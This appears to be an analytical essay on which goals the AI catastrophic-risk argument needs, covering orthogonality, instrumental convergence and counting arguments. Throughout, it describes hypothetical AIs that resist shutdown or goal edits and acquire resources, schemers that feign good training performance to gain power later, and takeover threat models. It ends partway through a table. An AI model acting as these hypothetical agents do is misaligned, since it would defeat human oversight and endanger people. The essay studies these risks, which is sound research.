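# Which goals a capable AI must be able to pursue for the catastrophic-risk argument to work

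## The catastrophic-risk argument and its premise about goals

Some researchers think that AI far more capable than people could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control over its future. One of several arguments for this conclusion concerns the goals of AI systems. A machine might be extremely good at achieving its goals, have goals that are terrible for us, and never be led by its intelligence to change them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea behind this worry the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can, in principle, be combined with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else.

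That thesis is very broad, and critics have objected to its breadth. How much their objections weaken the catastrophic-risk argument depends on how much of the thesis the argument uses.

### The argument in four steps

1. AI systems may become far more capable than people.
2. The final goals of such a system may conflict with ours.
3. Most goals of that kind give a capable agent reason to gain resources and resist interference.
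4. So humanity may lose control to it.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least once many AI systems work together, because people can copy software perfectly and run it faster on faster hardware, and the copies can share what they learn. They call a system superintelligent only if it outperforms large organisations of human experts at virtually everything people do. An example of such an organisation is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on one problem. They stress that a superintelligent system would still not be all-knowing or all-powerful, but the catastrophic-risk argument requires only a system that would win a conflict with us. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger,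 tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point to the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

The catastrophic-risk argument is about agents, which are roughly systems that have goals in the world and act on them. An AI that is capable but has no such goals is only a tool. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks it far from obvious that a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but expects people to build agents anyway, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

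Giving an agent the right goals is then the hard part. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume that human preferences are too complex to write down, so an AI always works from an approximation. Even a sceptic such as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that training can go wrong to some degree. Designers may reward the wrong thing, or a system may pick up a goal that fits its training situations but differs from the intended one in other situations. A misaligned goal is one that differs from what people intended or would want. It may be harmless, as in Thorstad's example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

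Instrumental convergence could make an odd goal dangerous, because agents with many different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Bostrom argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't calculate anything while switched off. It also has a reason to stop people from editing its goal, since a later version that no longer cared about pi would produce fewer digits. More computers would let it calculate more digits, without limit, so it has a reason to acquire them too. A modest goal would not obviously prevent this. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps acquiring resources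 to recheck the count, as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it cares about to do so.

This step appears in newspapers in plainer words. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as warning that even without a bad actor, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

Tarsney lists several ways humanity could lose control. The AI's success in gaining power might itself disempower humanity, the AI might use its power to achieve a final goal that is catastrophic for us, or wiping us out first might be its best way to gain power. Marklund and colleagues add a formal result. In their model, an agent that acts at random is useless but safe; for example, a humanoid robot running an untrained network just falls over. But an agent that knows its environment and maximises an arbitrary score will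 rearrange the world to raise that score. Under their conditions, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good outcomes. The proof concerns an idealised agent that always finds the best policy for its score, which no real system does.

Thorstad mainly disputes convergence. An agent won't necessarily seek power regardless of the harm to others just because power would be useful for its goal. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. So anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments fall short. This demand is fair, but Thorstad's restraint in the bank example comes from other final goals. An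 agent that wants only digits of pi has no such goals, so the objection gives little reason to expect restraint from it. The dispute then returns to which final goals capable systems will have.

### Where orthogonality enters

The word "orthogonality" does not appear in any of the four steps, or in the six premises of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument. Thorstad sets out those premises as follows: (1) powerful AI agents will become feasible; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive; (4) some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will scale to the disempowerment of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

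Tarsney uses the orthogonality thesis to support one of the argument's premises. If agents have some bad tendency by default, the argument needs the claim that nobody can be very confident, before deploying a new agent, that training has removed that tendency. Tarsney bases this claim partly on the difficulty of alignment and partly on orthogonality. Being very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that an AI will care about human welfare or what is morally good, or that it will dislike power.

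Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is meant to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would surely be too clever to devote itself to making paperclips (the stock example of a pointless goal, also from Bostrom). Some critics deny that intelligence and values can be separated at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start.

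Bostrom claims much more than is needed to block the reply: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. So even if wanting paperclips is irrational in some richer sense, an agent that wants them could still be very good at getting them. Bostrom allows for "weak constraints". A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

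Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the thesis but concedes that it is false if "taken literally". Armstrong excludes agents that want to be less efficient, and goals so complex that they cripple any agent that holds them, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

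Both versions of the thesis are about what can exist. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. It does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects humans. So the thesis can't be used to predict which goals a real training process will produce. Armstrong thinks it matters to AI designers mainly as a warning not to count on intelligence to supply good goals.

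### Weak and strong forms

The logical possibility of an agent with a strange goal also leaves open how capable it could be for the resources it requires. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky addresses this in a wiki entry, *Orthogonality Thesis*, by splitting the thesis into a weak form and a strong one.

Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We could earn the money without special intellectual trouble, by estimating how many paperclips each policy would produce and choosing one that produced many, while still meeting needs such as eating. Making paperclips is therefore a tractable goal, meaning that a capable agent can feasibly work out which actions would achieve it. According to the weak form of the thesis, it follows that at least one possible agent has making paperclips as its own goal. According to the strong form, this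 agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and is "as tractable as the goal". An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well as we could for pay.

Some goals are intractable. One example is making the SHA512 hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short string of digits in a way that nobody knows how to steer. We wouldn't know where to begin on this goal, however large the reward. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis therefore implies nothing about whether an agent could pursue it competently.

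Yudkowsky also defines tractability narrowly, to keep the thesis from being true by definition. It covers only the problem of finding actions that achieve the goal in the world. If an agent had special difficulty remaining a paperclip maximiser, or building successors that also wanted paperclips, that would be evidence against the thesis rather than a sign that the goal was intractable.

The alien example shows that minds like ours can manage the planning problem, but it doesn't establish the strong form's additional claim that a mind with paperclips as its only final goal would plan equally well. People who make paperclips for pay still have human motives, such as curiosity, hunger and greed, which have influenced them throughout their education.

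### An agent with a replaceable goal

The cleanest argument that such minds are possible is a construction. Build an agent out of a world model, which predicts what would happen under each plan, an objective, which gives each outcome a score, and a search, which finds the plan with the best expected score. Write P(o | π) for the probability of outcome o under plan π, and U(o) for the score of that outcome. The agent picks the plan π that maximises

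Σ P(o | π) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The agent's goal appears only in U. Suppose the agent can build either a factory that will make a thousand paperclips or a hospital that will treat five hundred patients. It will build the factory if U counts paperclips and the hospital if U counts patients. Its predictions and search are the same in both cases. Replacing U with any other scoring rule gives an equally good planner with a different final goal, so orthogonality holds by design for agents of this type.

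The best-studied agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a theoretical limit of machine intelligence. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as it observes more, and plans with the resulting mixture. No other agent achieves a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with those weights.

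The original AIXI maximises a reward signal, which is a narrow goal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend it to any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and prove that a best policy then exists. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility as closely as you like. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time step at which it presses. It should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. So even here, the claim that an agent can pursue "more or less any goal" has exceptions. The extended agent still scores histories of its own actions and observations, so a goal about diamonds in the world has to be expressed through the evidence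 the agent would get about them.

Still, the construction covers an enormous range of goals, and it contradicts the view that every possible superintelligence must end up benevolent. Its weakness is the amount of computation it requires. An agent with ten available actions and a plan of twenty steps already has 10^20 sequences to compare, and AIXI has to weigh the results across every computable environment. Hutter (2003) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is uncomputable and offers a bounded version, AIXItl, limited to programs of length l that run for time t. Its computation time is of the order t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, 2^l is already around 10^30.

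Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved something stronger: AIXI as usually defined is not even limit computable, which means that no program can converge on its choices by revising its guesses forever. (Versions that settle for slightly less than the best policy are limit computable, as Wyeth and Hutter note from later work, but that is a long way from practical.)

Systems that work in practice don't rely on brute-force search. Genewein and colleagues observe that adding computing power to such a search fails in chess and in virtually every other domain beyond toy ones. Progress has come from built-in assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates that reduce the search. These shortcuts may suit some goals better than others. A chess engine's estimate of how good a position is helps it to win, but would be little use if the goal became arranging the pawns in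 a pretty pattern. You could change the engine's objective, but you would also need to develop new shortcuts.

### The realizability challenge

The critics' strongest objection, the realizability challenge, is that efficient agents may not exist for every goal, because the agents known to accept any goal need unlimited or absurdly large computing power. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the comments under an earlier copy of Yudkowsky's entry, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. He thought the only robust argument for orthogonality was that it probably holds for unbounded agents, which "doesn't speak to efficiency". If "arbitrarily intelligent" includes a brute-force search with unlimited computing power, the thesis is of little use for forecasting.

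Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on people who think that all AIs will end up valuing sapient life. They have to claim that engineers can compress the huge ideal agent into a practical one when its goal is to protect sapient life, but not when its goal is paperclips. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that. This is a strong answer to people who expect automatic benevolence. It is weaker against Christiano, who did not expect benevolence and needs only the possibility that some goals are harder than others to pursue efficiently.

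Armstrong tries to bridge the gap with a thought experiment in which an AIXI-like super-agent is given a goal G and designs an ordinary agent, one that fits in our universe, to pursue it. If the super-agent succeeds, then an efficient agent with goal G can exist, even though the super-agent itself cannot. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must accept that the super-agent would fail for some G, and that a human society with a million years and vast resources would fail too. These claims do sound extraordinary, but Armstrong admits that they follow from the first claim on the list, that no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist. If that were true, the super-agent would fail because there would be no such algorithm to find. The thought experiment therefore illustrates what denying the thesis implies, but gives little independent evidence against the denial.

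Armstrong's strongest argument is a different one on the list. A well-resourced society that badly wanted to achieve G could surely make progress toward it, and a society is a kind of real-world agent. This is decent evidence that an agent can have odd goals and still be quite competent, but we can't infer much from it about how close such a society would come to the best possible agent.

### Three claims about goals

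Much of the disagreement is about degree, so some notation helps. Let T be the set of tractable goals and K the set of catastrophic goals, meaning misaligned goals whose capable pursuit would kill or permanently disempower humanity. Paperclip-making belongs to T, and also to K if Bostrom is right about where pursuing it leads. Thorstad's doubts about convergence are then doubts about how large K is.

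Now fix a budget of computing power, data and time, and let C(g) be the capability of the best agent with goal g that the budget allows. The relative efficiency of the goal is

e(g) = C(g) / the highest C(h) for any goal h,

a number between 0 and 1. In the same comment thread, Yudkowsky suggested counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, which amounts to e(paperclips) = 0.95. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, with the ratio approaching 1 as systems grow more sophisticated.

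Three different claims can then stand in for "the orthogonality thesis":

- **All-goals claim:** e(g) is close to 1 for every g in T (leaving out, with Armstrong, goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence).
- **Some-goals claim:** for at least one g in both T and K, e(g) is at or above a threshold τ, the share of the best possible capability at which an agent could overpower humanity.
- **Likely-goals claim:** there is a substantial probability that the ways people actually train AI will produce a system with a goal in both T and K and with capability at or above τ.

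The all-goals claim implies the some-goals claim as long as T and K overlap and τ is not too close to 1, but the reverse does not hold. If the best possible agent wants to help people, a paperclip maximiser reaches e = 0.8, and 0.6 is enough to overpower humanity, then the all-goals claim is false and the some-goals claim is true. The realizability challenge directly threatens the all-goals claim, since one tractable goal with a low e(g) refutes it. To refute the some-goals claim, a critic has to show that e(g) is below τ for every goal g in both T and K.

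The likely-goals claim implies the some-goals claim, because training can't produce an agent that can't exist. But neither of the claims about possible agents implies the likely-goals claim without a premise about how training selects goals, as in the counting argument that nearly all available goals are bad. For example, a paperclip maximiser could be possible, efficient and lethal even if no actual training run would ever produce one.

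## The view that the argument needs nearly all goals

The best reason to think the thesis has to be broad is that breadth helps turn a claim about possible AIs into a prediction about the one we will get. The prediction relies on a counting argument, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) sets out and then criticises. According to this argument, a superintelligent AI will have one of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. So unless we have good reason to think that training strongly favours that fraction, the AI will probably have a goal that leads to our deaths.

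The all-goals claim supports one step of this. If only a few goals could go with high capability, the share of safe goals in the whole space would tell us little about capable AIs, because we would need the share among those few. In terms of odds:

odds that a capable AI is safe = odds that a random goal is safe × P(capable | safe goal) / P(capable | unsafe goal).

The last factor equals 1 if safe and unsafe goals are equally compatible with capability. The all-goals claim doesn't quite establish this, because it is about the best agent that could exist with each goal, and developers might find some of those agents more easily than others. But it removes one obvious reason to expect the factor to be far from 1.

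### From a count to a probability

Suppose that one goal in a million is safe, that all the others are catastrophic, and that training is equally likely to produce any of them. The chance of catastrophe is then 99.9999%. This chance barely falls if the all-goals claim is somewhat false. If a safe goal were a thousand times as likely as an unsafe one to come with high capability, the chance of safety would still be only about one in a thousand.

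The assumption of an even draw matters much more. Suppose there are a trillion goals, of which a million are safe, but training can produce only a thousand of them, of which 500 are safe. An even draw from the thousand gives a risk of one half. Adding another trillion catastrophic goals that training never produces would leave the risk at one half. If training produces one of the 500 safe goals nine times out of ten, the risk falls to one in ten. In both cases, the risk doesn't depend on the share of safe goals in the whole space.

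These numbers also depend on classing every goal as either safe or catastrophic. Thorstad points out that being misaligned in the ordinary sense is a much weaker condition than having a catastrophic goal. To cause a catastrophe, an AI has to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs disempowerment. Counting every goal that differs from ours would therefore overstate the danger.

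A counting argument is stronger when it concludes only that something exists. Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital considers minds that take a million bits to describe. A claim that at least one of these minds has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. Yudkowsky admits that this argument is very generic and would work equally well for any property of a mind. It is a decent reason to expect that there is a paperclip maximiser among possible minds, but it doesn't show how often training would produce one.

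One reason to treat training as something like a draw from the whole space of goals is that we don't know what goals it will produce. Tarsney works out what follows from this ignorance without assuming that every utility function is equally likely. The weaker assumptions are that swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. If this agent has to choose between two positions, and one opens up every prospect that the other does and more, it is more likely to choose that more powerful position. If the extra power expands its prospects in every direction, as money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

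Real choices usually make some things possible and rule out others, and Tarsney proves that no notion of power defined independently of an agent's final goals can rank all of the agent's options. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The swapping assumption reflects ignorance about the agent's preferences. If a flourishing humanity is one of a thousand possible outcomes, the agent is just as likely to rank any one of the other 999 first. This is reasonable if we know nothing about the agent, but developers know something about it because they have rewarded some outcomes over others throughout training. Tarsney accordingly treats power-seeking as only a default tendency, which training might or might not remove.

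### The parody about overfitting

The best-known dispute about counting concerns schemers, which Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines as AIs that try to score well in training as part of a plan to get power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Power is useful for many goals, so many goals could make an AI scheme, whereas an AI that scores well without scheming needs fairly specific ones. In that sense, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training. Carlsmith prefers a less precise version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith put the overall probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming the AI has goals and understands its own situation.

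Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Among the functions that fit a network's training data, those that fail on new data vastly outnumber those that succeed. The same counting logic would lead us to expect trained networks to overfit, learning the training examples and failing on everything else.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that Caballero and colleagues trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems that use numbers of up to four digits. A network could get all 992 right and give any answers to the other 99,999,008, and the number of ways of doing so has about 430 million digits. The proportion of these that get at least half of the unseen problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. Yet networks trained this way do generalise to new problems. Wider networks can represent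 even more of the functions that fit the training problems but fail on new ones, and they usually generalise better.

Goldstein and colleagues showed that real networks can represent the bad functions by rewarding networks for doing badly on data held out from training. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were often close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of the new cases right.

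Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we apply it to the six faces of a die, each face has a one-in-six chance, but if we apply it to the die's possible orientations in space, the die should almost always come to rest on a corner, which hardly ever happens.

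Belrose and Pope also doubt that indifference should be applied to goals. It may be acceptable to apply it to whatever is most fundamental in a system, and a goal would be fundamental in an AI whose goal can be replaced, like the planner built around U. But they expect a trained network to learn many habits suited to particular contexts, and they think people then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

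I think the parody succeeds against the bare inference from "most are bad" to "we will get a bad one".

 Getting from there to 0.1% takes more, namely evidence that whatever makes networks generalise also steers them away from dangerous goals.

Carlsmith's reply to the essay makes this point with a story about Bob, who went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, it is sensible to guess that Bob chose a Chinese restaurant. Then we learn that Bob also went golfing, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. This shows that counts don't settle what Bob does, but it gives us little reason to think Bob avoids Chinese food. Carlsmith adds that a schemer doesn't obviously fail to generalise. It pursues the same goal during and after training, and gives the right answers in training because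 they serve that goal.

### What to count

Another reply, from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's weights, or the programs that could produce a behaviour, rather than the behaviours themselves. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one line fits them, but endless other functions memorise the points and take arbitrary values elsewhere. Among programs of a given length, though, many more produce the line. The code for the line is short, so the remaining space can be filled with unused code in a huge number of ways, while a program for arbitrary values needs that space to store them. Counting programs therefore favours the line and predicts that a network will generalise.

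The discussion under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a companion critique by Alex Turner, raises the possibility that this was devised afterwards to save the argument, but it also quotes an earlier talk in which Hubinger had already noted that one behaviour can have several implementations.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, applied the corrected count to goals in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. Byrnes argues that a dictionary's worth of possible goals (aardvarks, abacuses and so on) far outnumbers the single goal of helpfulness. Equivalently, a design that leaves the goal open to be filled at random is simpler than one that specifies helpfulness. Byrnes argues that training data wouldn't exclude the odd goals, because a capable AI with any of them would do best by giving the right answers until training ended. Byrnes concedes that deception takes extra computation,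 since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and agrees that counting is negligible evidence if we have other reasons to rule out AIs that scheme in this way.

This repairs the argument, but the argument now depends less on the number of possible goals. Another commenter asked what counting adds once we weigh possibilities by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1000 flips, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Countless bizarre goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the AI learned none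 of them. But that AI was far too simple to scheme, so the result doesn't answer Byrnes.

The newest treatment, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, illustrates the problem of what to count with Bertrand's paradox. If you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and pick a chord of the circle at random, the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you pick it. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random radius and then a random point along it for the chord to cross at right angles, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to pick, and the essay argues that the same is true of a "random" superintelligent AI.

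A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of picking goals, unless we built a lot of specific information into the method. The essay's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution gives smart animals legs quite readily. Gyges similarly compares these arguments, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, to the creationist argument that functional proteins are too rare among all possible proteins to have arisen without a designer.

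The defender in that exchange, though, treated the count as only a starting point. Using numbers invented for illustration, this commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10^9999, then raised it to around 20% for a network that starts from ordinary pretraining, and to perhaps 50% after further training. On these figures, the count shows that friendliness needs an explanation, but nearly all of the final probability comes from beliefs about training. The essay's author also accepts that counting provides some evidence, so the two sides are closer than Belrose and Pope's title suggests.

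### How much selection would be enough

*Scheming AIs* gives an optimistic estimate of how much selection training would need to overcome a large majority of schemer-like goals. If there were 2^100 (about 10^30) such goals for every other goal, 100 bits of selection would be enough, because each bit halves the remaining possibilities. A hundred extra training updates might supply those bits. The one-in-a-million example would need only 20 bits. Both calculations assume that the updates select against schemer-like goals, which they would not do if a schemer and an honest AI behaved identically in training.

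A theorem from Marklund and colleagues points the other way. It concerns the information about our preferences that an objective has to carry if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely:

I ≥ D / p.

Here I is that information in bits, and D measures how far safe performance is from the performance of an agent maximising a random objective. For each outcome, a capable agent trying to produce it has some chance of success, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these chances. Suppose safety requires an expected score of 0.5, where the best possible score is 1, and the theorem's baseline for a random objective is one in a million. Then D is about 9 bits. If p is also one in a million, the objective needs at least 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte.

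The large number comes from p. The objective has to cover a long list of safe fallback outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an AI that maintains a company's software, fully describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of any other. Under an assumption like that, no network could learn addition from 992 examples either. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that this may not help much, because if similar outcomes are about equally attainable, a whole group can be as hard to reach as one of its members. But an agent that knows the value of one group still can't infer the value of the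 next, whereas human preferences have patterns that run across very different situations. The bound therefore shows how demanding the task is when generalisation is poor, but not whether generalisation will be poor, which is what the people arguing about counting disagree on.

### Why hope for alignment also uses breadth

Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital draws a hopeful conclusion from orthogonality, that it is possible to build a nice AI, although people mostly cite orthogonality as a reason for worry. The entry also draws the worrying conclusion that the attempt can fail, and that an AI with the wrong goal will not then decide to be nice on its own.

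The hopeful proposition needs human-friendly goals to be efficient. Suppose the best agent with such a goal had a relative efficiency of 0.5, while a paperclip maximiser reached 1. Careful developers could still build a friendly AI, but a careless rival with the same budget could build something much more capable. The all-goals claim rules this out, provided that being nice is a tractable goal. Yudkowsky includes this condition by applying the claim to niceness only in a sense definite enough that a person offered a huge payment could work out what to do.

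The worrying proposition relies on an agent having a reason to protect its own goal. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, and a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent for a similar reason.

One efficient human-friendly goal would be enough for the first of these propositions. The second has to cover whatever goal results from a failed attempt. Nobody can list those goals in advance, so a claim about nearly all goals is convenient, but the proposition only has to hold for the goals that failures actually produce. Someone who rejects the all-goals claim could still accept both propositions, but would have to argue for each separately.

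Neither proposition says how often developers will succeed, since the thesis concerns only which agents are possible.

### How people read the thesis

Many readers nevertheless take orthogonality to be a claim about likelihood. The name encourages this reading, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, and so does some of Bostrom's wording. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares Bostrom's 2012 paper with his book *Superintelligence* and finds that the book no longer calls the constraints on combining goals and intelligence "weak". But the book still says that its qualifications should not obscure "the basic point about the independence of intelligence and motivation". In probability theory, independence would mean that knowing an agent's intelligence tells you nothing about its goals. Bostrom can't have meant quite that, because he also argued that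 an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to create.

Other writers have gone further. Denkenberger and colleagues, in a paper on the cost-effectiveness of preparing for catastrophes, cite Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". In describing the scenario most associated with *Superintelligence*, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, uses the counting argument to explain what orthogonality means, asking why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to.

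Two polls by a member of the effective altruism community, where the thesis is well known, also provide a little evidence of how people read it. In the first, an informal poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies that intelligence and final goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one, though some may have understood "no relationship" to mean only that neither strictly implies the other. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible, but an early comment had called the statistical reading clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. The pollster guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists familiar with the thesis read it as a claim of independence. The polls show that the broad reading is common enough to cause confusion, but not whether most people hold it, because the samples are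 small and the answers are sensitive to wording.

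## The view that a few catastrophic and tractable goals are enough

One dangerous goal is enough to make a capable AI dangerous. Composing limericks is a tractable goal, since people can do it. If somebody proved that an agent with only that final goal would always be bad at planning, the proof would refute the all-goals claim. But there would be just as much reason to worry about agents that want paperclips.

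Such an exception doesn't refute the some-goals claim as long as a highly capable agent can have at least one other goal in the overlap between T and K (the goals that are both tractable and catastrophic). To refute the claim, a critic has to rule out every goal in the overlap, either one at a time or with a general argument, for instance that all highly capable agents become benevolent.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that the orthogonality thesis may be stronger than the argument needs. The thesis implies that a superintelligence could have bad goals, but that might be possible even if the thesis is false. Dung defends the thesis anyway, because a successful defence would also show that bad goals are possible. Dung adds that an AI might not need to be superintelligent to overpower humanity, if it surpassed people in some strategically important fields.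 In that case τ, the share of the best possible capability that an AI would need, may be well below 1.

A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on the cost of building AI systems that can switch between arbitrary goals, writes that "only a very weak form of orthogonality" is necessary for dangerously unaligned AI to be the default. A very weak form is enough to make dangerous AI possible. But "the default" means what usually happens, and even the strongest claim about which agents can exist doesn't establish that.

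Some critics think the argument must assume much more than this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But a paperclip scenario assumes only that one bizarre value can accompany great intelligence. Intelligence could be closely tied to values and still be dangerous if some of those values were dangerous. The same paper points out that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. An AI whose intelligence was tied to a concern for its own survival would not obviously be safer for us than one without that concern.

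### What the goal has to be like

To support the argument, and to matter in practice, a goal has to meet five conditions:

1. An agent that pursued it capably would come into conflict with human survival or human control.
2. The goal is tractable.
3. More resources or more long-term influence would keep helping the agent to achieve it.
4. An agent can have the goal and still be highly capable, which in the earlier notation means that e(g) is at least τ.
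5. Some real process, such as training or deliberate design, could produce an agent with this goal.

The fifth condition goes beyond the some-goals claim, which is only about agents that could exist. It is there because a goal that nobody could give to an AI, even by accident, would not matter in practice.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses an example to show why misalignment alone is not enough for a catastrophe. An AI runs an electrical grid that is meant to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This could seriously harm town B, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future, because the AI isn't trying to gain or keep power. The AI would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

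Carlsmith describes two ways a strategically capable AI might still be safe in this situation. It might never consider plans that involve seizing power, or such plans might score very low on its objectives. Carlsmith hopes that training can produce both kinds of system, but suspects that the first would be "a delicate dance", because the AI would have to keep ignoring something useful it could see.

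A goal can easily meet the third condition. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have a reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe, to build stronger defences and compute better plans for the planet. Discounting the future steeply wouldn't necessarily remove that reason. An agent might place almost no value today on resources gained in 100 million years, but it would discount the effort of launching a probe at that time by the same factor. The incentive is weaker when resources are hard to acquire or when rivals already hold them.

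Carlsmith also uses this to explain why most people don't seem especially hungry for power. Few of us try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most of us would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. So if an AI doesn't seek power while power is hard to get, that is weak evidence about what it would do if power became easy to get.

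In a small experimental illustration, OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and then to lock away the ramps before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith cautions that the environment was very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning the AIs did. The trainers also weren't trying to discourage the AIs from taking control of objects, whereas developers of a powerful system presumably would.

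### Six goals

The table applies the five conditions to six possible final goals. In each case, the agent has no other final goal that would restrain it.

| Final goal | Conflicts with human survival or control | Tractable | More resources or influence keep helping | Compatible with high capability | A real process could produce it | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, but few people would want to | Yes |
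| A company's profit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Its own measured reward | Depends on how far ahead it cares | Yes | Depends on how far ahead it cares | Probably | Yes | Sometimes |
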